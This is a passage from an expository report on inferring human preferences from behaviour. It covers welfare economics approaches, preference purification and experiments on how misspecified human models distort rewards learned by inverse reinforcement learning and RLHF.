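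In the pessimistic scenario, the machine forms categories for preferences, beliefs and biases that fit the labelled examples but misclassify other cases. More labels correct some errors, but new ones appear in cases the labels don't cover. Armstrong offers some reasons to take this scenario seriously. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, as the chocolate model shows, and very different from hindsight bias or racial bias. Some biases may therefore have more in common with preferences than with one another. The brain also reuses its parts. For example, the moral preference for purity draws on the emotion of disgust.

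He illustrates the difficulty of using D′ with a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation was genuine, what Herodotus had experienced and how warfare has changed since, rather than simply record a ranking of three outcomes. She would use her theory of mind to answer these questions. A machine that lacks a theory of mind cannot easily acquire one from the remark.

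The same two scenarios arise if the machine tries to find theory of mind in the brain and copy it. Armstrong calls this part of the brain the "Human Agency Interpreter". In the optimistic scenario, a few examples and an encyclopaedia article are enough to identify it. In the pessimistic one, it is as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are, and the machine already needs a human theory of mind to find it.

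Greater intelligence would not help in the pessimistic scenario, because the machine's problem is a lack of labels. Even an ideal reasoner will misclassify pictures if it has wrong labels or too few examples of the ambiguous cases. Armstrong does not say which scenario is more likely. The chocolate model supports his point that biases can resemble preferences, but it also gives some reason for optimism, because one assumption was enough to separate them once the internal messages were visible.

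### Counting only unambiguous choices

Economists face a version of this problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. Their traditional method, revealed preference, gives no clear answer when someone chooses differently depending on the time of day or the order of the menu. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give up the search for underlying preferences and judge welfare by choices alone.

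Bernheim and Rangel separate the options in a choice from its ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner should not count when judging the result. Examples include how the options are presented, or a number the person has just heard. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

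In one of their examples, a person chooses from menus made up of three options.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

The person's choices between pairs form a cycle, since she chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. The relation P* avoids the cycle by using her choices from all four menus. She never chooses b when a is available, so a P* b. She never chooses c when b is available, so b P* c. She chooses c from the menu of a and c but a from the full menu, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. On the full menu, a is the only option that the planner cannot improve on, because a P* b and b P* c. On the menu of a and c, the planner has no basis for preferring either.

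Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never produces a circle, provided that the data include a choice from every finite menu. They also prove that it makes the finest distinctions of any relation that never overrules a choice. However, it leaves the planner with some ambiguity. For instance, the chocolate buyer always takes the bar over 50p and always takes £4 over the bar. If he is offered an amount between £1 and £3, his choice depends on the wheel, so P* does not rank the bar against the money.

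In this result, the wheel counts as an ancillary condition and the nuts count as part of the chocolate. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the two by asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A bar with nuts tastes the same whoever chooses it, while a number heard just before choosing affects only the chooser. This test matches ordinary human judgement, but it would also classify the wheel's effect on H′ as irrelevant, because it does not depend on what happens inside the agent. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line differently, and consider it an advantage that their method shows where such disagreements arise.

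Where the line is drawn between ancillary conditions and those relevant to welfare can decide the answer. Bernheim and Rangel regard hunger as relevant to welfare. If tiredness is like hunger, Ann's choice of television on evenings when she is tired is unambiguous, and her brother is right. If tiredness is an ancillary condition, her choices conflict and P* does not rank the options. Bernheim and Rangel also allow analysts to exclude some choices from the data, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated. Excluding these choices would make the method more decisive, but the analyst would need a theory of mind to identify them.

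Their approach doesn't have to refute the interpretation that people want the opposite of what they choose, because it relies only on choices. They suggest that choices deserve respect in themselves, not because they reflect something else. This is also a normative assumption, though a modest one. It would be a poor guide to helping a smoker who wishes he could stop, because the planner can never conclude that buying cigarettes was a mistake unless someone excludes those purchases from the data.

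### Purifying preferences

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification.

One of the methods they describe is for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a psychological model to these answers, with numbers for how much the patient exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities. She then replaces these numbers with the values a perfectly rational person would have, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment. In the terms used here, she assumes a form for the planner p, infers the reward function R, and applies a better planner to R.

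Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a consistent R exists. The method seems to imply that each person has an "inner rational agent" with complete and stable preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts them. They point out that nobody has given a psychological account of this agent's reasoning. Defenders might identify it with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. But the reflective system evolved later and mainly assists the automatic one, so there is no reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

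One of their examples is a coffee mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

They develop the objection with the example of Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If nothing in his reasoning determines how to weigh one against the other, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. Removing all of Joe's mistakes would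 therefore leave his choice as dependent on the display as before.

This differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which too many reward functions fit the behaviour. Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit, in which case any reward function that ranks them attributes to him a preference he does not have. The objection does not apply in every case. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that buys energy on a needlessly expensive tariff has probably made a mistake, because the product is identical and nearly everyone would rather pay less for it.

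Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but others have defended purification. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work was one of its targets, published a comment on the critique. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind purification by appealing to structural rationality rather than to a reasoning process inside the person. This may remove the need for an inner agent, but consistency alone does not determine the mug's value, because a student could become consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or something in between.

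### Replacing preferences with agreed standards

If people often lack settled preferences, and others disagree about which of their choices are mistakes, a helper might do better to aim at something other than satisfying their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow task would follow criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards.

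Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward functions poorly represent what people value. People construct preferences from reasons and values, change them over time, and sometimes cannot rank two values on a common scale. Inferring a reward function is therefore suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. They cover many topics briefly and describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda rather than a decisive argument. For this report, the paper is most useful for separating what a person wants from what a helper should do.

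Agreed standards would reduce the need for interpretation. Suppose a smoker asks an assistant to order a packet of cigarettes. If the standard is to order any legal product that an adult requests, the assistant needs to understand his words but not whether he wishes he could stop. If the standard is to act as a good assistant would, the assistant may have to judge whether the request reflects what he really wants, which brings back the difficulties of inferring preferences.

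The negotiators would also have to interpret people's preferences, deciding whether those who accept a standard understand it, mean what they say and would still accept it after reflection. The assistant can follow a simple rule about cigarettes without making a judgement about each smoker only because the negotiators have already made one about smokers in general.

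## What experiments show when the interpretation is wrong

Engineers who build systems that learn from people choose an interpretation before they collect any data. This interpretation is a formula for how preferences produce behaviour, and it fixes the planner p. An algorithm then searches for the reward function R that makes the observed behaviour most probable. The usual formula is noisy rationality, which assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better actions. If the formula doesn't describe the person, the algorithm still returns a reward function, and nothing in the result reveals the error.

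### How a repeated mistake becomes a strong preference

Suppose Ann is a little less regular than before. She goes to the gym on four rested evenings out of five, but on only one tired evening in twenty. The intended interpretation is correct, so on a tired evening exercise is worth 0.4 more to her than television. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality works out the values from how often she chooses each option. With two options, the formula rearranges to

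Q(television) − Q(gym) = σ · ln( P(television) / P(gym) ).

If σ is 1, television leads by ln 19, or 2.9, on tired evenings, and the gym leads by ln 4, or 1.4, on rested ones. The algorithm infers that Ann wants television when she is tired about twice as strongly as she wants exercise when she is rested. The more reliably tiredness makes her give in, the stronger the preference for television it infers. If she gave in on 999 tired evenings out of 1,000, television's lead would grow to 6.9.

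Changing σ rescales both gaps but reverses neither. Under noisy rationality with two options, mistakes must be less common than the right choice, so whatever Ann does more than half the time is taken to be what she wants.

### Writing a known bias into the model

If researchers can describe a bias, they can put it in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1 and delays in days, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her today. When the thirtieth day comes, she switches to preferring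 the $100.

The agents in their experiments walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Suppose that a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 (the numbers are invented), and that the shortest way to the café passes the doughnut shop. When the shop is three steps away and the café five, their discounted values are 1.5 and 1.67, so the walker sets off for the café. At the shop door the values are 6 and 3.3, so she stops for a doughnut. A "naive" walker does not foresee this, while a "sophisticated" walker does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

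The algorithm considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculates how probable each one is given the walker's path. In one test, a walker bought doughnuts on two trips and took the long way to the café on another. The algorithm put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A version without time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

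Evans and colleagues could not check this against the walker's real preferences because she was fictional, so they compared the algorithm with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The data on explanations are better evidence. In one test, 120 people saw signs that a walker liked the café and then rated explanations of a single trip. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants, who lacked this background, wrote their own explanations, and the three most plausible ones matched the algorithm's.

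These experiments test whether the algorithm interprets people as other people do. That makes sense if human judgement is the standard, but using it as the standard is itself a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues listed finding an alternative standard as a priority.

### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

The method also depends on including the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and a helper acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

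Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by learning the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning the planner without added assumptions. They therefore began by assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in all similar tasks, but this assumption still allows the negated interpretation.

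The experimenters tested two ways of excluding the wrong interpretation. In the first, they told the network the true rewards for some tasks, so that it could learn the demonstrator's planner from those tasks and apply it to the others. In the second, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a perfect simulated agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

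The demonstrators were all simulated and included an optimal agent, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, an overconfident one and an underconfident one, each with and without random noise. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

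Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, a network trained on the assumption of perfect optimality scored 67.0 per cent, and one trained on the assumption of noisy rationality scored 79.7. The average rose to 86.4 with the near-optimal start and to 89.5 with known rewards on some tasks. A wrong assumption could lower the score much more in particular cases. When the demonstrator was optimal apart from noise, assuming perfect optimality scored 8.5 per cent, compared with 90.7 for noisy rationality.

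Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. These are the figures for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Reward earned (% of maximum) | Moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, no network | 98.1 | 25.7 |
| Known rewards on some tasks | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Near-optimal start | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Neither assumption | 2.6 | 72.4 |

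The method with neither assumption predicted the moves best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. The exact planner predicted the moves less well but learned much more about what the demonstrator wanted. This can happen because several moves are often equally good, so an observer can know the goal and still guess the wrong move. Choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would have meant picking the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

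The score is also 2.6 for all twelve demonstrators. This may be an error in the table, or the inferred rewards may have hardly depended on which demonstrator the network observed.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a bias was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. Better networks should reduce that loss, but they would still need a starting assumption, because the network without one failed even though it fitted the behaviour well.

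### How far a small error spreads

Every model of a person is at least slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards, and identifies conditions under which the error in the rewards stays small.

The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. Suppose a driver turns the wheel by exactly 3.217 degrees, and an algorithm infers the reward function that best explains this. Hong and colleagues can construct a driver with a very different reward function who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm's model predicts, except for a narrow spike of extra probability at 3.217 degrees. The spike barely changes her behaviour overall, but it is the true reason for the angle, and the model omits it. The squared error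 in the inferred reward parameters can then exceed half of the largest possible value, however small the error in the model.

This driver is contrived, since her bias has to match the data precisely. For more natural cases, Hong and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with a constant c measuring how sharply it curves. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

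expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, between what the person does and what the model says she would do. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The condition fails in at least one simple navigation task, but it held for many of the biases they simulated. In grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the rewards, and the same was true of a bias they derived from real players.

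The result is encouraging for anyone trying to improve models of people, but D is hard to measure because it compares Ann's behaviour with what the model predicts given her true reward function. An observer who doesn't know that function cannot calculate D by checking predictions. Her brother's interpretation, for example, predicts all her evenings correctly. But if the intended interpretation is right, his planner is badly wrong, because given her true rewards it would predict that she goes to the gym when she is tired.

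Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic than Hong and colleagues in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that the squared distance between reward functions is misleading, because two functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if two reward functions rank all policies the same way. This improves on their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they could only classify reward functions as equivalent or not.

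Let g be the way a person's behaviour really depends on her rewards, and f the way the algorithm assumes it does. The core of their definition is that f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.

Whenever the algorithm explains the person's behaviour by the reward function R₁ and the true reward function is R₂, the two must be close. Skalse and Abate analyse the common models and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

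Suppose the gym is worth 0.01 more to someone than television. If she were noisily rational with σ = 1, she would choose the gym 50.25 per cent of the time. If some quirk lowers this to 49.75 per cent, the algorithm infers that television is worth 0.01 more. On Skalse and Abate's scale, this error is 1, the maximum, because the order has reversed. Measured by squared distance, the error is tiny, and a helper who acted on it would leave her only 0.01 worse off each evening. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore partly about what counts as a large error. A small numerical error is reassuring when the true differences are known to be large, but an observer who is still inferring the rewards does not know whether they are.

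### The assumed level of rationality

Researchers who use noisy rationality also have to choose the amount of noise. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) express it with β = 1/σ, so a high β means few mistakes. They note that many earlier researchers left β at 1.

Suppose an observer is considering two hypotheses about Ann's tired evenings, that exercise is worth 0.4 more to her than television or 0.4 less. Each evening she watches television multiplies the odds in favour of the second, wrong hypothesis by e^(0.4β). After ten such evenings, even odds become 1.5 to 1 if the observer assumes a β of 0.1, 55 to 1 if it is 1, and about 485 million to 1 if it is 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, when someone makes a bad choice, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.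 If she chooses well, assuming too low a β only makes the observer slower to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β.

When a mistake is systematic, like Ann's, assuming a low β only delays the error. With β at 0.1, the odds still reach 485 million to 1, but after 500 evenings instead of ten.

Ghosal and colleagues preferred to estimate β. They gave a simulated person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that fitted best. They then used this estimate to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was noisily rational, the estimate worked almost as well as the true β. It also helped when the person was short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help when the person was an optimist who overestimated the chance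 of good outcomes. When the optimism was strong, every candidate reward function fitted the behaviour about equally badly, so no value of β could identify the right one.

In a repeat of the experiment with seven people, each person received five reward functions to pursue in a grid world and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating β improved the inferences from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, but the result fits the simulations.

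A bias can even be useful to an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, includes a walker near a hole with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational walker avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so her path doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so her path does show this, but an observer who assumed she was rational would misread it.

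### Judgements that train AI systems

Chatbot developers mostly infer rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers choose the better of two answers, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot to earn more of that reward. The usual formula is again noisy rationality, applied to one pair at a time.

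*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the data omit something that influences the choices. The paper calls this hidden context, which includes who the labeller is, what instructions she received, and many kinds of irrationality. In its example, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of whom come from richer families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students.

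Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant then gains users 1.2 units on average. But users prefer leaving it out in four out of five comparisons, so the fitted reward function scores mentioning it 1.4 lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of fitting always ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another option. The ranking therefore depends on how often people prefer an option, and may not reflect how much it matters to them.

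One person's choices can produce the same result. If Ann is tired on four evenings out of five and the data do not record tiredness, the algorithm learns that she prefers television in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In real chatbot data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this method revealed where the two conflicted. For Ann, a wide range would show that something is missing from the data, but not whether tiredness is a reason for her choice or an obstacle to it.

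Labellers' beliefs about the system are another kind of hidden context. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff or a long one inland. Two labellers may both want a quick journey without a crash, but one who thinks the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, while one who thinks it may swerve should prefer the inland one. In their model, a labeller judges each action by how well things would go if the car continued to drive as she expects.

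The first experiment used simulated labellers on a grid of 49 squares, where the reward was 200 for reaching the goal, −200 for entering either of two cliff squares, and −1 for every other step. The agent moved at random with a fixed probability, and each labeller held a belief about that probability. When the agent never moved at random, labels from someone who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, while labels from someone who expected random moves half the time led to 3.47. When the agent did move at random half the time, an accurate belief led to −7.36. The belief that it never moved at random led to −8.45, because the agent trained on those labels learned to walk too close to the cliff. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10 per cent noise, where the belief that the agent never moved at random led to a return of 3.11, compared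 with 1.47 for an accurate belief.

They also proved an upper bound on the loss in expected return in a simplified setting with noiseless labels. If the labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal belief by δ, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can reduce the expected return by up to 10.

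For the human study, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare pairs of driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one saved time and the other left more room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

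The study is evidence that a short video can change people's answers, presumably without changing what they want from a car. An algorithm that ignores their beliefs would infer from the difference in answers that one group values safety more.

### Training people to fit the model

All the remedies so far adjust the model to fit the person. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether people can be influenced to fit the model. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle, which loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

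Models of preference can make different predictions about such paths. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. On one path it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. On the other it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. The *partial return* model, the usual one in RLHF, compares these totals and predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the detour. The *regret* model compares how far each path falls short of the best possible play. The detour leaves the vehicle nine moves away and falls 5 points short, while the direct path loses nothing, so the regret model predicts that more than 99 per cent will prefer the direct path.

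Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model. In one experiment they displayed each path's total reward (its partial return) or its regret beside the path. In another they taught people to calculate one of these measures, and in a variant they tested them on a different task after the training. In a separate experiment they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. They also reworded the question in a task with random tunnels, where they included a model based on how much a path improves the expected total reward. This model differs from regret only when chance affects the outcome.

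| Intervention | Target model | People per group | Answers closer to the model? | Better rewards learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the model | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then change the task | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
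| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reword it, random task | Change in expected total | 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

The control groups were of similar size. The last column is a judgement from graphs of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving, so it is less certain than the previous column.

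Displaying the numbers is impractical because it requires already knowing the rewards. Training worked well but was tiring, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why the regret training did not carry over to a new task. People's answers also fit the regret model better without any training than they fit the partial return model after training for it. In the random task, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to think about the expected total, but it significantly moved their answers towards regret instead.

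In one row of the table, the algorithm inferred worse rewards from people taught the partial return model than from untrained people, even though the taught people followed the model closely and the algorithm assumed that same model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of partial return, since several reward functions can fit the same answers. Even with a correct planner, an algorithm can therefore infer the wrong rewards if the behaviour contains too little information about them.

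### What a known reward can show

These studies differ in what the researchers assumed and in what they could check.

| Study | Assumed | Learned | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The possible kinds of bias | Utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise | None; human judges instead |
| Shah and colleagues | One planner across tasks, plus some known rewards or near-optimality | Planner and rewards | Known, simulated |
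| Hong and colleagues, theory | A model of the person | Reward parameters | Assumed to exist and be unique |
| Skalse and Abate | A model of the person | Reward function | Assumed to exist |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Noisy rationality | β, then rewards | Known, simulated or assigned |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, chatbot data | How utilities produce comparisons | A range of utilities for each answer | Unknown |
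| Dandekar and colleagues, grid | How beliefs affect labels | A policy | Known, simulated |
| Dandekar and colleagues, driving | No reward model | Differences between groups | Unknown |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | One of three preference models | Reward function | Known, assigned |

A simulated demonstrator resembles the chess program with its source code intact, because someone wrote R into the slot. Experiments on such demonstrators are useful for exposing bad methods. If an algorithm cannot recover the goal of a short-sighted agent on a grid, there is little reason to trust it to infer Ann's preferences. Success is weaker evidence that a method works on people, because researchers can simulate only the biases they know how to describe, and a person may not have a slot for R.

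Giving real people a reward function to pursue is a better test, because the experimenters don't choose the mistakes people make. But the experimenters know the true reward only if the participants adopted the assigned one and were not mainly trying to finish quickly. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as assuming that they can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. Applying the results to people's own goals also requires assuming, as Shah and colleagues do, that people plan the same way for assigned goals as for their own.

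Suppose someone pays Ann to go to the gym on tired evenings and uses her failures to go to estimate how badly tiredness affects her. If the money gets her there every time, the estimated β will be too high for her unpaid evenings, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If she stays at home anyway, her brother can say that she values rest more than the money. Her behaviour depends on both the known payment and her own unknown rewards.

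The same difficulty affects any attempt to change people to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This is plausible in their experiments, because the rewards were a list of points that everyone had learned. But if labellers were judging by their own values, their answers could change after training either because they reported the same preferences differently or because their preferences had changed, and we could not tell which from the answers alone.

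Training may still be a good solution when people know what they want and differ only in how they report it, much as patients give more useful pain scores once a doctor has explained the scale. It helps less with someone like Ann, whose answer depends on the question. She may well choose the evening on the sofa if asked which of her tired evenings had the better immediate outcome, but she will probably choose the one at the gym if asked which reflected better decision-making. A separate model could fit each set of answers closely, and whoever worded the labelling form would have chosen between her brother's interpretation and the intended one.
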